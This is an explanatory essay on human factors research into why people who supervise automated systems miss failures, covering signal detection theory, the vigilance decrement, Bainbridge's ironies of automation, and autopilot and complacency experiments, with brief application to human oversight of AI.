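# Why people who monitor automated systems often miss the moment to intervene

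## What a person must do to catch an automated system's mistake

Many automated systems are watched by a person whose job is to step in when something goes wrong. Pilots watch autopilots, nurses watch the pumps that deliver drugs into a patient's vein, drivers watch cars that steer themselves, and programmers watch AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Monitoring means watching such a system to notice when a person must act. Intervention means stopping the system, correcting it or taking over from it. People often fail to notice that they should intervene, or notice too late, even when they would have known what to do. Researchers in human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that deals with people working with machines, have studied this failure for decades.

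### From instruction to intervention

In July 2009 a Swedish couple on holiday set out by car from Venice for Capri, an island in the Gulf of Naples, but followed their satellite navigation device to Carpi, an industrial town in northern Italy about 660 kilometres from the island. According to Fox News' *GPS typo leads couple 400 miles off course*, they had misspelled the destination, while The Local's *GPS mix up sends Swedish couple on impromptu Italian odessy* (2009) attributed the confusion to the device. The couple found out only when they asked at the tourist office for the Blue Grotto, a sea cave on Capri. A town hall spokesman said they had not even wondered why they hadn't crossed a bridge or taken a boat.

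The trip has the same stages as far more serious work with automation. A person instructs the system, activates it, monitors it and intervenes if necessary. On the trip, instructing the system means typing a destination, and activating it means accepting the route and driving off. In *Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan divides the supervisor's work slightly more finely, into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The instruction stage is when a person decides what the system should do, enters the instructions and activates the system.

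If Fox News has the story right, the couple could have caught the mistake during the instruction stage by reading the five letters of the destination's name. Catching it became harder once they were on the road, because the device was correctly directing them to Carpi. The evidence of a mistake was now in the landscape, where there was no sea.

A person monitoring an automated system must therefore know what it should do next as well as see what it is doing now. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, illustrates this with a coffee maker. A person who sets the timer and goes to bed is out of the loop, and neither has nor needs control. A person who controls a machine directly is in the loop. Someone who must supervise the coffee maker all night is "on the loop". The machine would have to display its current state, and the supervisor would have to know which state comes next, when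 it is due and what might prevent it.

Barshi, a NASA researcher with airline pilot ratings, gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which was shot down in 1983. The flight was probably lost in part because the pilots did not recognise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in "heading mode" and never switched to "navigation mode". A failure that sets off no alarm and leaves the system looking normal is called a silent failure.

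### Why the chances multiply

To catch a mistake, a person has to look at the right place while the evidence is there, notice the cue, understand what it means, decide that it calls for action, and act in time. The Swedish couple managed the first step, since they looked out of the windscreen for the whole drive. They failed to notice the cue, or perhaps to understand it (we don't know from the newspapers whether the missing sea ever puzzled them). Acting in time hardly mattered, because they could get back into the car and drive south.

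Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances of success multiply. Take some invented numbers. Suppose a person has a 0.8 chance of looking and noticing, a 0.7 chance of then understanding the cue and deciding to act, and a 0.8 chance of then acting in time. The chance of a successful intervention is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448, or about 0.45.

No single number there looks alarming, and yet this person fails to stop more than half of the mistakes. Perfect noticing would only raise the result to 0.56. (The multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent of each other, provided that each number is the chance of success given that the earlier steps went well.)

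The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the reliability of plant operators in a similar way. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, by Chang, Xing and DeJesus Segarra, describes a method that splits an operator's task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. It then combines the failure chances by a "probabilistic sum", which multiplies the chances of success and subtracts the result from 1. For example, failure chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.55. The method includes a separate term for the probability that the action takes longer than the time available, so an operator who does everything correctly can still fail by being slow.

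The method's own error probabilities can be much lower than the invented ones. For a straightforward procedure with many steps, Chang and colleagues cite a base error probability of 1 in 1,000, which rises by a tenth if nobody backs up or checks the operator. But carrying out a known procedure differs from noticing that something has gone wrong, which has a separate theory.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

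Signal detection theory describes how an observer tells a real signal from ordinary events when the evidence is noisy. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until they have enough evidence to intervene.

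An observer's hit rate is the share of real failures that they report, and the failures they don't report are misses. Their false alarm rate is the share of normal events that they wrongly report as failures. Judging an observer requires both rates, because someone who reports every event as a failure has a hit rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

Sensitivity is how well the observer tells a real signal from normal events, whatever their readiness to report one. The usual measure is

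d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. An observer with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or roughly 2.5. Somebody who guesses has equal hit and false alarm rates, and so a d′ of zero.

The response criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. A stricter criterion lowers both the false alarm rate and the hit rate. It does not change d′, at least in the standard model, which assumes that the evidence from failures and the evidence from normal events follow bell curves of equal width.

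Two people can miss the same number of failures for different reasons. One can't tell a failure from normal operation, and a better display or better training might help. The other can tell but won't speak up without overwhelming evidence, perhaps because stopping the system was embarrassing the last three times, so a new display will do little to help.

In experiments, monitors also become less likely to detect problems, or slower to respond to them, as a watch goes on. This is called the vigilance decrement. Monitors can also show automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. A complacent monitor may miss a failure because they never looked at the evidence, but researchers can't tell from the hit rate alone whether a monitor didn't look or looked and didn't see the failure.

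### When failures are rare

Suppose an automated system takes 1,000 actions and gets one of them wrong, and the person watching has the 80% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate from above. On average, this person will stop the system about 51 times. About 50 of those stops will be false alarms (5% of the 999 correct actions), and 0.8 will be warranted.

Even a good observer can make more false stops than correct ones when the system rarely fails. If the system failed 100 times in 1,000, the same observer would make 80 correct stops and 45 false ones, so most stops would be justified.

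Changing the criterion doesn't solve the observer's problem either. In the table's illustrative figures, d′ stays at about 2.5 and the failure rate at one in 1,000, while only the amount of evidence the observer requires changes.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Expected stops per 1,000 actions | Expected warranted stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 95% | 20% | about 201 | 0.95 |
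| Middle | 80% | 5% | about 51 | 0.80 |
| Strict | 27% | 0.1% | about 1.3 | 0.27 |

A strict observer, who intervenes only on strong evidence, rarely stops the system unnecessarily but misses nearly three-quarters of failures. To catch 80% of failures and have at least half of the stops be warranted, an observer would need a d′ (a measure of how well they distinguish failures from normal operation) of about 4.

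In the middle row there are about 62 false alarms for every real catch, so stopping is still worthwhile on average if a missed failure does more than about 62 times as much harm as a needless stop. That could easily be true of a drug overdose. But false alarms waste the overseer's time and irritate colleagues today, whereas the failure will probably not come this week. Gaube and colleagues note that the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions shape how overseers interpret what they see, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of an AI system's output. I expect both to push people towards the bottom row.

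### Bainbridge's impossible task

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to do what they can't. The operator must still monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge gave two reasons why she thought people were unsuited to monitoring automated systems. The first, based on vigilance experiments, is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do that part of the job, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

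Bainbridge's second reason applies even if people never get bored. The plant uses a computer because it can weigh more variables than the operator, faster and by more exact criteria. The operator therefore can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem "acceptable". Bainbridge called this task impossible, because if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should decide which of its decisions to accept.

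Automation can also hide the evidence of a fault. Suppose a controller keeps the level in a tank steady while a leak slowly grows. It opens the inlet a little further each hour, so the level looks normal until the inlet is fully open. Bainbridge described this kind of camouflage and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Taking over is difficult because manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a monitor who must suddenly take over has no such period. Something unusual has usually just happened, so the job also requires more skill than average. Bainbridge described the whole problem as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only somebody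 actively controlling the process could do. The problem arises when monitoring is passive, meaning that the monitor takes no part in controlling the task.

The argument also applies to AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where the people whose imperfections an AI system is meant to overcome can end up overseeing it. It also cites cases in which human operators did catch automated systems' errors, so "impossible" is too strong as a general verdict. A monitor doesn't always have to be better than the machine. The couple in Carpi could not have computed a faster route than their device, but they knew that Capri was an island, which was enough to expose the mistake. Bainbridge's second reason is strongest where the monitor has no such independent knowledge and can only find the right answer by redoing the computer's calculation.

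### What monitoring and intervention require

European law nevertheless asks for human monitors: Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, sets out what has to be in place for such oversight to work. For monitoring they name three preconditions:

- Information availability: the relevant cues exist where the overseer can get at them, and arrive early enough.
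- Information detection: the overseer can notice the cues and tell them apart from everything else on display.
- Information interpretation: the overseer can combine and weigh the cues to judge how likely and how serious a problem is.

One of their worked examples shows why availability comes first. In it, a hiring manager oversees an AI system that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. Poor audio makes the system's transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores. A manager who sees only a score between 0 and 100 can't detect this problem, however alert and well trained. The manager in the example therefore gets a tool that warns of poor audio and high word error rates in the transcripts.

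To intervene, an overseer must be capable of acting, and a feasible action must exist. Capability requires authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, as well as coordination when several people share the job. An action is feasible if it addresses the risk and the overseer can carry it out in the circumstances without too great a burden. These two conditions build on earlier work on effective oversight.

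The framework is a checklist drawn from existing research. The researchers who developed it tried it out by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, but they did not measure whether overseers who meet the preconditions catch more errors. They also concede that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting AI agents.

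Still, the list separates failures that are easy to confuse. A junior employee who sees the problem but lacks permission to stop the system fails on capability. An air traffic controller may have full authority to intervene and still face a feasibility problem, because aircraft in flight cannot stop while someone works out what has gone wrong.

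## The clock test and the decline of attention over a watch

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching comes from research that began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth accepted a commission to find out why radar operators in British aircraft were missing German submarines. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), he examined the operators' working conditions and then reproduced them in a laboratory. The experiment he published in 1948 started the systematic study of vigilance, or sustained attention to rare and unpredictable signals.

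### A clock that sometimes skips

Mackworth's observers watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second, and had to report when it jumped two steps at once. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half hour. Both could be right if every half hour included ten minutes without double jumps. About one movement in 100 was a signal at the first rate, and about one in 150 at the second.

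The task was easy at any given moment, but after about half an hour the observers were missing many more double jumps, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the two-hour watch. In most later studies, performance similarly fell steeply at first, then declined more slowly or leveled off. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on air traffic control, says the decline can appear within five minutes if the signals are very hard to see.

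*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three laboratories where about 30 signals appeared each hour. In one laboratory, observers detected about 85% of the signals at the start and about 75% at the end, so misses rose by about two-thirds, from about 15% to 25%. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%.

### Breaks, telephone calls and feedback

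Some of Mackworth's observers worked for half an hour, rested for half an hour and then went back to the clock. The break restored their performance completely.

Much shorter breaks can help too. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people watched a similar clock for double steps and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Over time, those who worked without breaks detected fewer double steps and reacted more slowly to the light. A 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

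Mackworth tried other ways of keeping people alert. One group had to listen for telephone instructions while watching the clock. The only call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Shalev reports that waiting for the call made these observers worse overall, but their performance improved sharply when it came. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. The experimenters told this group to be on high alert during that time and to expect more signals, but the warning had no effect.

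Klein and Feltmate conclude that interruptions helped but urging people to pay attention did not. The telephone call was both an interruption and a plea for effort, so by itself it can't show which mattered. The danger zone results give some support to their reading, because those observers had a reason to try harder and did no better.

Feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline. Feedback is easy to give in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows when every signal occurred. An aircrew in 1943 had no record of the submarines its radar operator had missed. An organisation can make feedback possible by adding artificial signals to the work, as some studies of baggage screeners have done with simulated threats.

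### Failing to see a signal and declining to report it

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling hit rate can mean lost sensitivity or a stricter response criterion, so researchers also need the false alarm rate to tell which.

Suppose that during a watch an observer's hit rate falls from 80% to 60%, while their false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%. The formula for d′ gives 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, at the start and 0.25 + 2.33, or about 2.6, at the end. The observer can still tell signals from normal events about as well as before, but now wants more evidence before reporting a signal. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 5%, d′ would have dropped to 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9, a real loss of sensitivity.

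The observer may also have stopped attending part of the time. Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, when they proposed studying people's decisions about whether to attend to the display. If an observer daydreams for a quarter of the watch and performs as well as ever for the rest, their hit rate falls from 80% to 60% and their false alarm rate from 5% to 3.75%. The formula then gives a d′ of about 2.0.

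| What happened during the watch | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Calculated d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet (start of the watch) | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| The criterion became stricter | 60% | 1% | 2.6 |
| Sensitivity fell | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| The observer was absent in mind for a quarter of the time | 60% | 3.75% | 2.0 |

In the last row, d′ falls even though the observer was as sensitive as before whenever they were paying attention. A researcher who looked only at the two rates would probably conclude, wrongly, that the observer had become less sensitive and adopted a somewhat stricter criterion.

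### The dispute over sensitivity

The first studies to apply signal detection theory to vigilance reached different conclusions. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became stricter about reporting signals over a watch but did not lose sensitivity. In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who asked people to detect brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that sensitivity did fall.

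In 1979 Raja Parasuraman offered an explanation for the conflict. He thought that sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and the observer had to hold a standard in memory. He tested this with two listening tasks. In one, people heard bursts of noise and had to notice when a burst contained a tone, so everything they needed was in the burst. In the other, they heard the same tone repeatedly and had to notice when it was slightly louder, so they had to remember how loud it usually was.

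The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, and at both speeds about one in 15 was a signal. After every sound, listeners rated their confidence on a four-category scale, which let Parasuraman estimate sensitivity (d′) more reliably than yes-or-no answers would have. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and speed, as would happen if all the listeners had become stricter about calling a sound a signal. Sensitivity fell only among listeners who had to remember the tone and heard the sounds at the faster rate.

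The loss of sensitivity looked much more common in a larger analysis by See and colleagues (1995), which combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. They divided the change in sensitivity from the first to the last part of each watch by a measure of the variability in the data. Sensitivity fell by an average of 0.73 on this scale, and most conditions showed some decline. Speed and memory still mattered, but their effects depended on whether people were judging a physical property such as brightness or a symbol such as a digit.

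Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that many of these declines could be artefacts. In a short, easy task, people make almost no false alarms even at the start. If they then become stricter about what they report as a signal, their hit rate can fall but their false alarm rate can barely drop further, so the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity.

The researchers tested the idea by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words all named everyday objects, which hardly anyone would mistake for an animal. For another group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, and these lures produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers analyzed only the responses to four-legged animals and lures, people had become stricter but no less sensitive. The apparent loss of sensitivity came back when they analyzed all the words together.

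Fraulini and colleagues (2017) disputed both the theory and the methods of that paper, and Klein and Feltmate agree that it ignored much of the earlier research. They don't accept that sensitivity never declines, but they report a reanalysis of another vigilance test in which the decline appeared only among people whose false alarm rate was close to zero, as Thomson's argument implies.

More recent work tries to measure inattention directly by varying signal strength. Observers who have lost sensitivity mostly miss signals that are hard to distinguish from normal events, while those whose attention has lapsed also miss obvious ones. Researchers can therefore plot the detection rate against signal strength and estimate the lapse rate from the misses that remain when the signal is strong.

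McCarley and Yamani did this in 2021 and found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a large existing dataset, they found more lapses but no good evidence of lower sensitivity. In 2026, McCarley, Yamani and three colleagues published a paper, cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*. Its title lists changes in bias, lapse rate and guess rate, "but not sensitivity".

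The evidence that people on watch adopt stricter criteria for reporting a signal, and that their attention lapses, is stronger than the evidence for a general loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals. Sensitivity may still fall in fast tasks that place heavy demands on memory. In a monitoring job, making a warning light easier to distinguish from its neighbours will do little to help someone who isn't looking at the panel.

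### Rare signals

People also miss more signals when signals are rare, even before they have had time to tire. In a 1969 visual search experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report whether one was slightly larger than the rest. The researchers varied the share of rows containing a larger disc from 2% to 36%. Both hits and false alarms increased as targets became more common, which means people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. Sensitivity did not change as the session went on.

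This reluctance may explain part of the vigilance decrement. Observers often begin a session expecting more signals than they will get. When few come, they lower their estimate and report fewer signals. Craig found strong support for this account in 1978 when he reanalysed 30 published studies. In most of them, people at first responded more often than signals occurred, and the two rates then moved closer together.

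The observer in this account is behaving sensibly, because when signals almost never come, an ambiguous event probably isn't one. But the same reasoning makes a person who monitors a very reliable system likely to dismiss weak evidence of a failure. The failure rate of such a system may be far below the 2% that Baddeley and Colquhoun used.

Training can counteract some of this. The National Research Council describes a study by Bisseret (1981) in which experienced air traffic controllers were more willing than trainees to call for a correction when two aircraft might be on conflicting courses. Bisseret thought the trainees were less willing because they were less certain, and recommended that training address the criterion, or how much evidence a controller needs before calling for a correction. Training of this kind has reduced the vigilance decrement in experiments but has not eliminated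 it.

### Why attention declines

Craig's account explains why people become stricter, but not why they stop attending. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue that vigilance uses up a limited supply of mental resources, so keeping watch is hard work even though it looks inactive.

People who do vigilance tasks report a heavy mental workload, comparable to solving problems or making decisions. Warm and colleagues tested whether these reports only reflect the effort of putting up with boredom. On a simulated air traffic display, they gave some people advance notice of conflicts between aircraft. The notice left them with less to do, which should have made the task more boring, but they reported a lower workload. Parasuraman's finding about speed and memory also fits the resource theory, since a fast task that loads memory should use up resources sooner.

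The theory has more trouble explaining recovery. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, object that it doesn't explain why the decline can start so soon or why a brief break can undo it. Jenkins's observers needed a break of only 30 seconds. The theory also has trouble explaining the effect of motivation. In two studies that Lupiáñez and colleagues discuss, people showed smaller declines when the researchers had raised their motivation and interest. A defender could reply that motivated people use more of their reserves, but that would mean the others still had some left.

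A rival explanation is that monitoring demands too little of people rather than too much. According to the mindlessness theory of Robertson and colleagues (1997), repetition makes responding automatic, and people then stop thinking about what they are doing. In their test, people see a stream of digits and must press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. People who often pressed the key by mistake also tended to report more slips of attention in everyday life.

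This theory plausibly describes someone approving the hundredth routine request of the day, but it is less convincing as an account of watching for rare signals. Bedi and colleagues (2024) found that people made errors on the digit test because they were too ready to press, and considered the digits too easy to tell apart for the test to measure vigilance. The theory also does not easily explain why performance declines in complex tasks that never become automatic, or why people report a heavy workload on a task that is supposed to demand too little.

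Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) combined parts of both views. They proposed that the supply of resources stays the same but people gradually lose control over where it goes, so more of it goes to thoughts unrelated to the task. Their theory fits the recent evidence for lapses better than the other two do. It also fits the motivation study by Schwartzman and colleagues, in which people reported more unrelated thoughts as their performance declined. This correlation can't show that the thoughts caused the decline, because people may start thinking about other things after they have stopped attending to the screen.

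Daydreaming is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because jumping spiders also get worse at detecting signals over time. Melrose and colleagues (2019) compared them with humans over three periods of about four minutes each. The humans' detection rate fell from about 80% to 70%, and the spiders' from about 57% to 40%. In a later experiment, caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. Something as basic as falling arousal probably contributes, at least in spiders.

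Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation is correct. Lupiáñez and colleagues, including Smilek, who helped develop the theory of drifting attention, expect several causes to interact. The theories have different practical consequences. If mental resources run out, the person monitoring needs rest or an easier task, but if attention drifts because the work seems pointless, feedback or more interesting duties might help just as much.

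### Radar operators, radiologists and lifeguards

Mackie in 1987 and Hancock in 2013 raised a more basic objection to this research, that real watches are unlike the laboratory. An experiment might cause the decline it measures by giving people a meaningless task and taking away every means of making it bearable.

Using signal detection theory can widen the gap between experiments and real watches, because estimating d′ requires a fair number of false alarms and people on a watch usually make very few. Jerison recalled that the psychologist Don Norman had suggested changing the experiments to produce more false alarms. Jerison objected that this might remove the features that made the task worth studying.

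Some of the better tests of the objection come from air traffic control. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had students watch 16 simulated aircraft for two hours on a console that closely resembled a real one. When a transponder failed, "XXX" replaced the aircraft's altitude. The students detected every one of these failures, and their response time stayed at about nine seconds throughout. They did worse when they had to compare altitudes to find two aircraft at the same height on the same path. They missed 4% of these cases in the first hour and 13% in the second, and their average response time rose from about 19 to 28 seconds.

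These were students with nothing else to do, whereas real controllers talk to pilots and direct traffic. Pigeau and colleagues (1995) tested 16 experienced operators at working consoles of NORAD, the North American air defence command, by mixing simulated aircraft with live traffic. The decline over a watch was much more limited than laboratory studies would suggest. The operators became slower only on the night shift, with one size of airspace, and for aircraft without transponders.

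The National Research Council found no evidence of a significant decline in vigilance among controllers within their normal limit of two hours at a position. In Canadian records of 265 operating irregularities, about 40% occurred in a controller's first half hour at the position and 70% in the first hour. These figures don't prove that controllers become safer the longer they work, because fewer controllers work a fourth half hour than a first, and traffic varies during a shift.

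Breast screening is even stronger evidence that decline is not inevitable. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that experts who read mammograms mostly improved with time on task. The paper gives several possible reasons. Mammograms are more varied than a radar screen, and the readers care about finding the disease. Perhaps most importantly, a tumour doesn't vanish after a second, and readers can look for as long as they need, within reason. A study of 22 airport baggage screeners, who also set their own pace, found only limited evidence of a decline.

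Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, accept that laboratory results don't always transfer, but say the underlying limits are real. They cite a recent scoping review of occupational vigilance, which found that vigilance consistently declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. In lifeguarding, where Sharpe has done much of the research, the decline can begin after five minutes. Experience and working memory affected the size of the decline but did not eliminate it.

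Some of their evidence is weaker than they make it sound. They say time on task alone accounts for most of the variation in performance, because effect sizes, measured by partial eta squared, often exceeded 0.70. But that measure leaves out variation due to other factors, including, in a typical study of this kind, stable differences between people, so it can't support the claim. They also cite radiologists who were less accurate after night shifts, but that could reflect lost sleep as much as a long watch.

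The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the jobs differ. A swimmer in trouble may be visible only briefly, so a lifeguard may not get a second look, while a radiologist can take more time over an image. Sharpe and colleagues consider passive monitoring of automation for rare failures perhaps the worst fit for human attention. People who do this work resemble lifeguards in that they can't pause what they are watching, since an aircraft keeps flying whether or not the crew is ready. Yet many automation failures last much longer than a double jump of Mackworth's pointer. An autopilot can stay in the wrong mode for hours, as it probably did on Korean Air Lines flight 007. Someone whose mind wanders for a minute can still catch such a failure if they look at the right display again and don't assume that the automation is working.

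## Simulator experiments in which the automation fails

People who monitor an autopilot usually have other duties and good reason to think it is flying correctly, whereas Mackworth's observers only watched and had no machine doing the work for them. From the 1960s onwards, researchers put people in front of simulators, made the automation fail without warning and recorded whether anyone noticed.

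### Flying by hand and watching the autopilot

In 1977 Ephrath and Curry found that pilots took longer to detect a failure in what they were controlling by hand than in what the autopilot was controlling while they watched. *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's 2019 review of research on failure detection, describes the experiment. Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft in "zero-zero" conditions, meaning they could see nothing outside. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways path, its descent, both or neither, and on some approaches control of the path or the descent failed. The only failures the pilots missed altogether were in whatever they were controlling by hand.

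Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel, at the University of Illinois, repeatedly found that people took longer to detect a failure when they were watching an autopilot than when they were steering. In one of these experiments, reported in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (1979), five people either used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen or watched an autopilot do it. The failure was a sudden change in the "order" of the system, which determines how the cursor responds to the stick. In a first-order system, the stick's position sets the cursor's speed, so the cursor stops when the stick returns to the centre. In a second-order system, it sets the cursor's acceleration, so the cursor keeps drifting after the stick is centred.

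Five people is a small sample, but Wickens and Kessel got the same result in several experiments over five years.

### What the hands know

A person controlling the system by hand knows what input they have just given, so if they push the stick left and the cursor keeps moving right, they can tell that something is wrong. They can also test a suspicion by wiggling the stick. Someone monitoring the autopilot sees only the cursor's movement, which depends on both the system and the autopilot. The autopilot may be compensating for the fault, like the controller that masked the leak in Bainbridge's tank.

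Wickens and Kessel at first attributed the advantage to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how hard they are pushing. They tested this by comparing a stick with 520 grams of resistance to one with none. If people relied on the force against their hand, they should have done worse with the loose stick, but they didn't. That result counts against force as the cue. The hand may still have helped, because people holding a loose stick can feel where their hand is and know which commands they have given.

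In another experiment, in 1980, Wickens and Kessel gave people a second task, either mental arithmetic or more tracking. Arithmetic made the watchers worse at detecting failures, but extra tracking did not. Among people in control, it was the extra tracking that made detection worse. Wickens and Kessel concluded that watchers relied on seeing and thinking, while people in control also used the mental resources that guide movement.

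Kessel and Wickens (1982) then tested whether the skill carried over from one role to the other. People who had first controlled the system by hand were better at detecting failures when they later watched an autopilot. Practice at watching did not help people detect failures when they later took control. So part of the advantage is knowledge of how the system should respond, which people keep when they switch from controlling to monitoring. Pilots who learned to fly before learning to monitor can draw on that knowledge, but people who have only ever watched a system run may lack it.

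In 1981 William Rouse suggested why Ephrath and Curry's pilots did better as watchers. In his account, controlling helps only if it provides cues that directly reveal the failure and the person has enough attention left to use them. Otherwise it just adds work. Following a target is fairly easy, and a change in the system's order immediately affects how the cursor responds to the stick, but landing an aircraft blind takes nearly all of a pilot's attention. Gawron finds Rouse's account very plausible.

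Workload can't explain everything, though. Ephrath and Curry found that detection times did not rise steadily as the pilots became busier, and concluded that being in control had an effect of its own. The missing cue may account for some of the rest. If an aircraft responds normally to the stick and the fault is in the guidance the pilot is following, the pilot can't feel the fault through the stick.

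Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) tested 18 air traffic controllers on a simulation of "free flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots choose their own routes and controllers mostly watch. The controllers were worse at detecting potential conflicts between aircraft when they were only monitoring, and also when traffic was heavy. Controllers have no control stick, so a loss of proprioception can't explain why monitoring made them worse. Memory is a likely explanation, since a controller who has just assigned an aircraft to an altitude has a reason to remember it. In another air traffic simulation, controllers who only monitored had a poorer grasp of the traffic but did not notice any difference.

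The kind of failure matters at least as much as who is in control. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft (18%), but only 5 of 216 in which it steered the aircraft slowly off course (2%). Without a caution light, they took an average of about 16 seconds to notice that the autopilot had stopped and 7 seconds to notice the drift. After the autopilot stops, the aircraft appears to fly normally until something disturbs it.

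Beringer and Harris (1997) found an even wider range of response times among 24 pilots. All of them recognised or responded to a violent roll within five seconds. The attitude indicator shows whether the wings are level, and pilots usually rely on it to detect a problem. When the indicator itself gradually became inaccurate, responses took from 13 seconds to more than four minutes.

### Taking over from outside the loop

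Even a person who notices a failure immediately may handle it badly. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a car navigation task. An expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, gave people different amounts of help, from none to full automation. Then it failed, and they had to decide for themselves.

After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding by hand. They could report the facts in front of them about as accurately as anyone else, but they were worse at saying what those facts meant. This loss of understanding was smaller when people had kept some part in the decisions.

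Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. It can't have come from skills fading over years, as Bainbridge described, because people in this experiment had only just stopped making the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed it to the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it. Being out of the loop makes people less likely to understand the cue or to act in time, and an alarm would not fix either problem.

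### Gauges that usually correct themselves

The best-known experiments on automation complacency tested whether automation's track record makes people stop checking it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Most of them tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while also supervising an automated routine that monitored a set of gauges. The routine detected and corrected most malfunctions, and people had to catch the rest.

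*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes how the gauges worked in a similar experiment with 24 people. Four pointers fluctuated around the middle of their scales, and sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one moved off centre. If the automation caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the pointer returned to the centre within four seconds. If the automation missed it, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the displaced pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared by itself. Someone who missed one of these silent failures got no sign of having done so.

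In the 1993 study, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions for some people, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. People with constant automation detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose automation varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. But when people only had to monitor the gauges, they detected almost every malfunction the automation missed, whether or not its reliability was constant.

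People could see the malfunctions, but they missed them when other tasks competed for their attention and the automation had behaved consistently. Boredom is a poor explanation, because the people who did best had the dullest job, monitoring with no other tasks. Mackworth's observers also had a single dull job and got worse at it, but the double jump of his pointer was over in a moment, whereas a displaced gauge stayed displaced for ten seconds.

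To explain why consistency should matter, the 1992 report used an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and strengthen that view each time the device behaves the same way. On this account, people whose automation performs at a constant level, whether good or bad, soon stop revising their opinion of it, while people whose automation is sometimes less reliable have a reason to keep checking it.

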